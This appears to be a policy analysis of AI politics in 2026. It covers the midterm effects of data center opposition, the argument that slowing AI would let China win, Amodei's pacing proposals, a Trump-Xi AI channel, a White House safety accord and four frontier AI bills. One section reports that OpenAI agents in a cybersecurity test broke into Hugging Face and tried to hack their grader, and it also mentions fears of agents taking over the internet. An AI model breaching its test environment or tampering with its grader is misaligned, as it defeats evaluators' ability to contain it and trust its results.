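The national swing explains most of the election results. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups spent almost nothing. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that the party's coalition agreed on opposing Trump but disagreed about which issues mattered most. In YouGov's tracking poll on the eve of the election, inflation was the top issue, 19 points ahead of jobs and the economy. Abbott and Shapiro had both turned against data centers, and each got the result his party was getting elsewhere.

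By a rough calculation, data centers could have added 1.8 points to the Democratic margin. This assumes that the 3% of voters who named them as their top issue voted 80% to 20% for Democrats and would otherwise have split evenly. Brown won Ohio by about five points. For data centers to account for that whole margin, they would have had to decide the votes of more than 8% of Ohio voters, with the same 80-20 split. This is possible in a state with 21 local measures on the ballot, but the national polls give no reason to assume it.

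Democrats and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, by Newsweek's count, but the election results don't show that the ads worked. The magazine Reason reported that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less to attack. Alternatively, Democrats may have used these ads mostly in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway.

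A stronger argument on the other side is that some of the voters who named prices as their main concern may have been thinking of data centers. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) also argues that the backlash helped Democrats. Climate Power, an advocacy group, reported an exit poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But the Rainey Center found that voters trusted the two parties equally on data centers, at 38% each, so the Democrats' advantage may be limited to the battlegrounds or may result from Climate Power's choice of questions.

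Data centers probably helped Democrats a little nationally and somewhat more in places like Ohio, but they are unlikely to have decided control of Congress. The issue had already changed policy before anyone voted, when Abbott paused construction.

### The China argument on the campaign trail

Few candidates appear to have relied on the argument that America needs data centers to beat China to superintelligence, though it was an obvious defense for anyone who believed in that race. Trump, who defended data centers more openly than any other national politician, told communities that they would be poor without them. Husted promised to protect people from higher bills. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad that promoted AI but warned against Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez rather than China, saying the two would regulate AI "for their benefit".

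The clearest use of the argument was against Bores, when the leaders of Leading the Future said laws like his would help China win. He lost, but to another supporter of AI safety, so the argument probably didn't persuade many voters in the heavily Democratic district.

Polling suggests why candidates might have avoided talking about a race with China. In a Rainey Center poll, 48% of voters wanted the country to put electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% wanted to make it easier to build them in America. The question didn't mention China, and voters could have taken "overseas" to mean a friendly country such as Norway, so a candidate who named China might have done better. But that candidate would still have had to explain why local residents should help pay for the race through their power bills.

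Abbott's reversal shows how little the argument influenced even a Republican governor in a close election. Pausing construction in Texas, one of the best places in the country to build data centers, is a serious setback to anyone who thinks computing power will decide the contest with China. Abbott blamed the pause on developers, who he said had failed to work with state and local governments and had "dug their own graves".

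## The argument that slowing AI would let China win

A governor can pause data centers in one state without thinking about China, because developers can build in another. Anyone who wants to slow AI nationwide has to answer the objection that China would keep going and take the lead.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised that objection in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. In September he called for a slowdown anyway. He was still worried about China, so his change of mind helps show how much of the objection a person can accept and still want AI to go slower.

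### Four premises

The argument against slowing down depends on four claims:

1. An American slowdown would not slow China.
2. The American lead is small enough to lose.
3. Losing it would be worse than the risks of going fast.
4. Nobody could verify an agreement under which both countries slowed.

**China would keep going.** Chinese officials have given no sign that they would follow an American slowdown. But Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones, through distillation and by copying methods that American releases have shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from them.

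That would protect only part of the lead. Suppose China is six months behind, both countries normally advance at the same speed, and American companies work at half speed for a year. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, China catches up by the end of the year. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, China slows to three-quarters speed and the lead shrinks to three months of normal progress. The lead stays at six months only if Chinese progress depends entirely on American progress.

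**America's lead is short.** If it is only several months, a year at half speed could use it up. One reply is that America can lengthen its lead through the tighter chip controls and curbs on distillation that Anthropic recommends. Amodei's plan relies on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for the United States to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

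Skeptics can answer that Washington hasn't kept its chip controls strict. Trump approved H200 sales to China, and smugglers have moved other chips there. A company that slowed down because it expected strict controls could lose its lead. But politicians who say the lead is too small to slow down and also support selling advanced chips to China can't consistently give this answer, because they are willing to shrink the lead for trade but not for safety.

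**Losing would be worse than the risks of speed.** Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to matter more than factories, energy and alliances.

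The strength of the China argument depends on how much slowing down would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, how much it would help China take the lead, and how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with the catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose racing carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI. Slowing down cuts that chance to 4% but raises the chance that China takes the lead from 10% to 30%. Because the first risk falls by 6 percentage points and the second rises by 20, slowing down is the worse choice only if a Chinese lead would be more than 30% as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, few people would say a Chinese lead is that bad. But if slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point, the threshold falls to 5%, and more people might accept the China argument.

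Defenders of racing can object that these numbers leave out careless Chinese developers. If the United States slowed down but China took the lead and its companies skipped safety work, the risk of catastrophe could stay as high as before. This is a good objection to the United States slowing down alone, but it is also a reason to want Chinese companies to slow down.

**Some object that nobody could verify an agreement**, because a laboratory can improve its algorithms without any outward sign. Supporters reply that inspectors could check a cruder measure, such as data center capacity. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on an investor's blog, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. Large data centers are hard to hide. The post argues that even a rough limit would cause a significant delay, because self-improving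 AI needs huge additions of computing capacity.

AI could still advance under a limit like this, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity and companies could find better algorithms using the data centers they already have. China would also have a reason to refuse the limit, because the United States has far more computing power and a cap on new construction would preserve that advantage.

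Inspectors inside AI companies could see more. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. American companies could accept American inspectors, but it is much harder to imagine Chinese inspectors at Anthropic or American ones at Alibaba.

These premises make a good case against the United States stopping on its own for a year, but a weaker one against a short delay or one that ends if China doesn't join. In the first example, a complete American halt of two weeks would shorten the lead by at most two weeks.

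Anthropic had drawn a similar distinction in June, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would only change who led the field, according to Quartz (2026). An analysis from a center at Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the company's proposal as a collective pause that would require verification and the participation of both the United States and China.

### The debate of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Late that month, employees of several leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

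Some people in the industry soon went further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. In the second week of September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence.

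In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

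He had considered earlier proposals for a pause pointless, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to check the work, without halting training. His plan had three steps:

- **Evaluators inside each company**, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
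- **Coordination among democracies** on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some forms of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- **Coordination with authoritarian governments**, as far as possible, with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, called this the first time a laboratory had committed to such measures on its own, but judged them modest.

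Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called the warning too weak in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026). She pointed to Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thought Trump's instincts about the race were right.

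In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can benefit if everyone slows down, because its competitors have less chance to overtake it. The support of two competitors, Altman and Musk, counts somewhat against the explanation that Anthropic wants to protect its lead, although all three companies could benefit from rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow.

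Trump replied in a September 14 social media post, cited in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and predicted that AI and data centers would do more for economic development than oil or the internet.

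One sentence of the post was about China. Trump denied that there would be a catastrophe, so he didn't have to argue that losing to China would be worse than one. His reply is therefore poor evidence that the China argument can persuade a leader who takes the danger seriously.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. He signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. The recess would have made it hard to pass a major bill even if Johnson had wanted one.

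Ted Cruz, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had taken positions on slowing AI before Amodei wrote his essay. Cruz wants to out-innovate China, which is hard to reconcile with a planned slowdown. Sanders proposed a pause on data centers that did not depend on China doing the same. Bannon had signed the statement against developing superintelligence despite years of hostility to Beijing, which shows that someone can see China as a dangerous rival and still not want to race it to superintelligence.

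Josh Hawley did something similar in the Senate. He had proposed cutting off nearly all AI cooperation with China, but he and Richard Blumenthal now sent congressional leaders a letter pressing for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced AI. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and said that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Johnson used the China argument to defend inaction, but Hawley, one of the Senate's strongest opponents of China, still asked for rules.

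### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026). His remark fits badly with Trump's claim that China would do nothing to get in AI's way, but Xi did not offer to slow down. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders rejected the American AI industry's calls to slow down.

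They did agree on two ways to talk about AI:

- **A channel for AI incidents.** One government could use it to tell the other that, for example, a cyberattack came from agents acting without orders.
- **A "Super Intelligence Dialogue"** on the technology's risks and benefits. Its next exchange was due by November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

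The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. AI was one item among many, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that China would also buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that two pandas would go to an American zoo.

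The AI commitments are political promises, not a treaty, so either government can drop them without breaking a law. They don't limit AI development, so inspectors would have nothing to verify. Both leaders could accept them without slowing down, as with their November agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

The talks are evidence against the claim that rivalry makes any agreement on AI impossible, but they don't show that China would accept a slowdown. An incident channel also gives the two sides practice in exchanging information, which they would need if they tried to verify limits.

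### Oversight without a new law

Trump signed a safety accord with six companies five days after meeting Xi and 15 days after calling fears of AI a hoax. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord left room for later legislation. Although the accord was called "morally binding", it created no enforceable rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

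On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Its other members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

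Trump described the Super Intelligence Force's job in the language of a race. In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he wrote that it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He added that it would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.

By early December the Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. They also write that a proposed requirement for approval before a model's release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which suggests that the government already approves frontier models informally before release.

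| Measure | Legal basis | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models, under the June 2 order | The president's authority over federal agencies | No, taking part is voluntary |
| September 29 accord | The companies' own promises | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's authority over his officials | No, it directs officials |
| December 31 deadline for auditors | No AI auditing statute; it builds on the accord | Not by itself |
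| Approval before release | No AI licensing statute | Not formally, but a company may find it hard to refuse |

The table gives the most likely legal basis for each measure. A president generally needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies, and Congress has not passed a law requiring a license for AI models.

The government can still put pressure on a company that refuses. In June, it blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, which showed that it could cut off a company's foreign customers without a new AI law. It can also buy from a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one. Such a case would be untested, and the commission would have to show that the broken promise misled customers.

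Informal approval has weaknesses that a law would reduce. Officials can make it stricter or looser without explaining why, and a later president can drop it. Officials could also favor some companies over others, and a court would have no published standard to apply.

Trump did more on safety than his words in September suggested. But none of these measures limits how fast a company can train new models or use AI to build better AI. Audits and approvals can delay a release, but the company can keep developing AI in the meantime. The China argument may therefore have helped prevent limits on the speed of development, even though it did not prevent oversight.

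### A speed limit for AI research

Amodei asked for such a limit on November 30, in the second part of his essay. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian countries must not build it first. But he proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

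In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) explains that a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The gap between 14 days and 90 shows the influence of competition. Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI if it alone waited three months. A law would delay both companies equally, but it would not delay Chinese companies. If the American lead is six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a third to a half of it, and each new generation of models would bring another wait.

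The real loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Its size depends on how much the new model would have sped up their work. A 90-day wait would lose them 45 days of work at the faster pace if the new model would have doubled the pace of research, or 18 days if it would have raised the pace by a quarter.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters to the China argument because if careful companies can make AI safe during a short wait, America can be both safe and ahead. Otherwise, Amodei has to choose between safety and staying ahead, and his plan doesn't settle which comes first.

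### Four bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had four main proposals for dealing with dangerous frontier models. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal dates from September 2025. Lori Trahan released the revised FRONTIER Act in November, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act around the start of December. The fourth, the SAFE AI Act, is a draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

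| | Hawley-Blumenthal | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | No license, but developers must take part in federal evaluation | No, but the government could block dangerous models | Yes, approval before release | Models must meet federal standards, and the government could block release |
| **Who tests** | Energy Department program | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
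| **Limits on capability growth** | None | None | None | A federal agency could set them |
| **Stronger state laws** | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| **Parties** | Both | Democratic | Democratic | Both |

Most of the details of the last three come from Hashim and colleagues, who consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is stricter than the word "evaluation" suggests, because it would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part in the evaluation.

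The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills that deals directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and follow limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, which matters because a model can speed up AI research without being released.

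But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it was signed. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, those parts would begin in July 2028, well after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might take over the internet. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but might not do so under a president who considered the danger a hoax.

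FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE differ mainly on licensing, testing and liability rather than China. Supporters of stricter rules have mostly dealt with China through other measures, such as Hawley's bill to cut off cooperation and the chip bills attached to the defense bill. This amounts to Amodei's approach of slowing down at home while making it harder for China to catch up.

Under the SAFE AI Act, regulators could also adjust limits in response to Chinese progress, because the law itself would not fix them. The center could loosen its limits if Chinese companies got too close, or tighten them if China agreed to do the same. The disadvantage is that companies could ask for looser limits every time a Chinese lab released an impressive model.

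Republicans need a message that fits their party's promise to beat China. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has argued that they should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, want AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. This requirement might not slow development much, so a politician can support it without rejecting the race with China.

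### Why Washington moved

It is unclear why Trump's administration moved from dismissing the danger to setting a deadline for safety auditors in less than three months. The summer's incidents explain Congress's actions better than Trump's. Hawley and Blumenthal cited them when they asked for a vote. Trump called the danger a hoax about two months after the Hugging Face attack, so the attack alone evidently did not persuade him.

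**Requests from companies** may have led to the accord, since the timing fits. Amodei published his essay on September 12, Altman and Musk backed it, and Trump signed the accord 17 days later. The accord also included outside checks similar to those Amodei wanted. Trump had a political reason to agree, since he could announce safety measures without fighting the companies they covered. But he left out the limits on the rate of progress that Amodei had also asked for.

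Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, when most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A voluntary accord let him respond to them without asking Congress for a law. Electoral pressure explains the auditing deadline less well, since the Force was still pursuing it after the midterms. It better explains the change in Congress, where Trahan stopped trying to override stronger state laws after Democrats won.

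**The interests of security agencies** go back furthest. Trump's order on early access to models and the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models both date from June, before the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wrote that same month that many policymakers were becoming more open to action. American spies could use an AI system that finds thousands of software vulnerabilities, but foreign spies could use it against the United States. This gives intelligence officials a reason to examine such a system before release, whether or not they worry about extinction. One of these officials now helps lead the Force.

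The government probably began checking models for security reasons, while Trump announced a broader accord in September because of the companies' requests and the election. Both are compatible with wanting to beat China, since an official who wants to win the race still doesn't want Chinese spies to steal a model or rogue agents to attack American networks.

The auditors' instructions will help separate these explanations. If the Force tells them to look mainly for hacking and weapons risks, security interests are probably in charge. If it also tells them to check whether companies can control their models, the summer's incidents and Amodei's warnings probably had more influence. Another test would be whether the administration punishes a company that misses the December 31 deadline, since it would have little reason to do so if it were only giving the industry what it asked for.

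## Whether more public attention leads to better AI policy

Public pressure helped defeat the ban on state AI laws and led governors to turn against data centers. But a popular measure can fail to reduce the harm that worries its supporters. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, thinks more attention often makes AI policy worse, but many AI safety campaigners think Congress will do nothing useful without it.

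### The argument for keeping some issues quiet

Leicht's *Seductive Salience* starts from the premise that AI's effects are hard to see. If AI speeds up drug research, few patients will know, and a danger such as an AI-designed pathogen may give no warning. Layoffs and data centers are easier to notice, so people blame AI for things that already bothered them. Politicians likewise add AI to their old messages because that is easier than building new ones. Bernie Sanders, for example, had fought corporate power for decades before he called for a pause.

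Support for AI rules then depends more on the public mood than on the rules' merits. If unemployment rises for some other reason, voters may still demand action against AI. Leicht can accept that dependence where a rough answer is good enough, but not where a slightly wrong rule could do the opposite of what lawmakers want.

Leicht counts frontier safety and international treaties among the policies that need precision. Strict rules on releasing models, for example, could lead a company to keep its best models for internal use. He told ChinaTalk that the truly frightening scenarios involve these internal models, which someone could steal or the company could lose control of.

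However, Congress would never quietly pass large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, so supporters need public anger, though they can prepare the details beforehand. Some politicians have suggested a "token tax" on the amount of AI a company uses. This would fall heavily on a company that kept all its staff and gave them AI tools, so Leicht would rather raise the corporate income tax.

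Leicht thinks broad coalitions are good at blocking measures and bad at writing them. He cites the alliance behind the 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws, whose members agreed much less on what Congress should pass instead. Congress has passed no frontier safety law since then, but Republican leaders' opposition to such laws would explain that just as well.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he had also warned safety groups against building a popular movement. He argued that movements need stable demands, but AI changes so fast that a demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would already have been unworkable. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits and still measure progress by the number of deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. He also expected other causes to take over such a movement, and thought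 politicians would dismiss even genuine public concern if they learned that safety funders had organized some of it.

Leicht's theory doesn't easily account for policies that need both precision and public pressure. He advises companies to compromise now because populists will otherwise impose something worse. But that threat works only if somebody stirs up the anger he wants safety groups to avoid. He accepts that advocates have good reason to appeal to the public if companies refuse all regulation.

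Keeping the public out of AI policy doesn't guarantee precision either. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the Treasury became heavily involved in AI after banks worried about cyberattacks contacted it. Voters had little to do with this, but he thinks the resulting policy suits cyberattacks much better than other dangers. Early access to a model lets defenders repair their software, but it wouldn't let them stockpile vaccines against every pathogen the model could design. Leicht blames officials' lack of preparation, which can lead to poor policy with or without public attention.

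### The case for a mass movement

**Companies get their way on policy when the public isn't paying attention.** Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that AI safety "will never have more power than the industry's hard power" unless it joins other constituencies. Pepper Culpepper's research on quiet politics supports his view.

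Leicht replies that safety groups have money and access, unlike small charities fighting the tobacco industry. The side that wanted stronger safeguards did outspend its opponents in the Bores primary, but much of its support came from Anthropic, so the race is weak evidence about groups without a rich company behind them.

**Quiet bargaining leaves out the people affected.** McCoy wants to organize people AI already harms because "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest". Transformer lists graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi, and notes that such people rarely work in AI safety. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains video creators to explain AI risk, asked of the field's experts, "how do you know how I feel?"

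The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that Trump's order against state AI laws favored industry lobbyists over consumers and advocates who had worked for years on state rules. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, criticizes safety politics itself. He fears a "techno-bureaucracy" of audits that leaves companies' demand for personal data unchallenged. Experts could thus write precise rules for a problem that other people would not have prioritized.

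**Legislators act only when voters care.** Bernie Sanders told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Congress had done "virtually nothing" to control AI. McCoy expects Congress to act eventually and to listen to whoever has organized by then. Treasury officials got involved without pressure from voters, but in that case the pressure came from powerful banks.

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants to bring people to the issue by "side roads", such as parents' fears for their children and neighbors' objections to data centers. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build AI drew a few hundred people at most, while data center measures won tens of thousands of votes that fall. In a 2025 survey cited by Transformer, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Safety advocates therefore need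 allies, but extinction risk might be the first issue those allies drop when bargaining begins.

Sherman's brief job at the Center for AI Safety also illustrates Leicht's worry that a movement could discredit experts. The center hired him to lead public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted his words. Leicht prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups can represent a real constituency without speaking for AI safety as a whole.

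Public opinion may also be steadier than Leicht fears. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in several countries had broadly similar preferences, favoring safety over innovation, public authority over self-regulation, and international rules over national ones. Legislators can take a general direction from these preferences, but not technical details such as how to test a model.

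### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center bill on March 25, 2026. Sanders had met the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares the month before. The bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and also lists job losses and surveillance as dangers.

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would do four things:

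- **Stop construction.** Companies could not build or upgrade AI data centers, or finish the ones under way. The definition covers sites that develop or run AI at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with very power-hungry or liquid-cooled equipment.
- **Set conditions for restarting.** Congress would first have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise power bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them.
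- **Ban exports.** American companies could not sell computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.
- **Require reports.** The Energy Department would publish each data center's use of water and energy every quarter.

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed a law that met the conditions and expressly ended it, though a later Congress could instead repeal the whole act.

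| Danger | What the halt would do | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Slow the growth of computing power | Training and internal use of models in existing data centers |
| Job losses | Limit how much AI companies can run | Systems that already replace workers |
| Surveillance | Very little | Existing cameras, data and models |
| Higher power bills | Stop new demand from AI data centers | The cost of plants and lines already built |

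Suppose, for illustration, that half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. A complete worldwide halt to growth in computing power would halve the pace, so a year's progress would take two years. But no one would have to use the extra time to work on safety.

Nat Purser, an advocate at the policy group Public Knowledge, doubts that the halt would be close to complete. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she notes that Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 while companies committed billions to neighboring countries. The export ban is meant to prevent this, and it would be very strict, because few if any countries have laws like those the bill describes, and the United States doesn't either. But factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so the ban's effect would depend largely on whether the Commerce Department could stop shipments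 from there.

The export ban is also a partial answer to the charge that the bill would help China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, compared a halt to "waving a surrender flag", according to Techstrong.it, but Sanders would end even the H200 sales that Trump approved. China could still use the time to improve its own chips, and Leicht fears America would then resume the contest without its main advantage.

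Purser also asks what Congress would do with the time a moratorium would provide. Sanders said in a speech that it would let the country "figure out how to ensure that AI is safe and effective", Mother Jones (2026) reported. But a good safety law alone would not end his moratorium, because its conditions on jobs, wealth and unions would remain. And since the law would require approval only before release, a company could still use a dangerous model internally. A bill about testing models would address Hinton's fear more directly.

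One reader replied to Purser that the bill helped build a coalition by introducing people worried about jobs or the environment to the larger risks of AI. Support for the bill in Congress grew. In March, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to advance (PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez had nine cosponsors when she introduced the House version on June 24 (her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). After the midterms, Josh Hawley called for a moratorium of his own, and senior House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

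Election results probably explain Hawley's call for a national data center moratorium better than any new concern about extinction. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes the call as a reaction to Republican losses. At their press conference, the House Democrats Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree criticized Trump's handling of AI and the cost of energy. The moratorium's supporters agree on stopping construction but might not agree on when to restart it, as Leicht would predict.

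Congress has not enacted a simpler measure either. In September, the House passed a bipartisan bill to make data centers cover their energy costs (Merino, 2026, *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*). Jon Husted's Senate bill on the subject then stalled, though Trump said he would have signed it. Public attention had put the problem on the agenda, but it may also have given each party a reason to deny the other a success before an election.

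The frontier AI bills of late 2026 fit Leicht's prediction less well. Their sponsors were working amid intense public concern, yet the SAFE AI Act would address the gap he worried about by requiring models to be tested before companies use them internally. However, voters were watching data centers much more closely than model testing, so specialists may have worked with little public attention, as he recommends. Congress hasn't passed any of these bills. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time, and he could still be right.

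### How far apart the parties are

Attention can also lead voters to take sides on AI by party. Purser warned that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a "left" issue. An earlier poll cited by GZERO Media had found almost no difference, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Polls from 2026, compiled by Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, show a clear gap:

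| Date | Pollster | Response | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 64% | 54% | 10 points |
| September | CBS News/YouGov | Companies should slow down or stop | 68% | 41% | 27 points |
| September | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| October | The Economist/YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% | 23 points |

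The questions and samples differed, so this comparison is a poor measure of change. But if the gap widened, it was mostly because Democrats became more worried. Republicans were at least as likely to say AI was moving too fast in the fall as in January. They stand out in the CBS poll, which asked what companies should do. Interviews for that poll began two days after Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so some Republicans may have been following him. Others may think AI is moving too fast but fear that slowing it would help China.

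The parties therefore disagree more about slowing AI than about whether it is moving too fast. This matters because Democrats need some Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and many more to override a veto. Democrats also have an incentive to make this a Democratic issue. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) presents opposition to data centers as a way to broaden the Democratic coalition across red and blue communities. Campaigning that way could win over Republican voters while making it harder for Republican senators to agree to a bill.

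Purser thought a progressive bill might instead prompt Republicans to think harder about AI. Hawley's call for a moratorium is a small sign of that, though he criticized AI companies long before the bill. The effect of public attention is also hard to separate from that of Trump, who is closely identified with the industry. A Democratic president who defended AI as strongly could partly reverse the gap.

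### The objection from democracy

Leicht wants to delay part of the public's say over a technology that could change everyone's life. Sanders takes the opposite view, objecting in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy.

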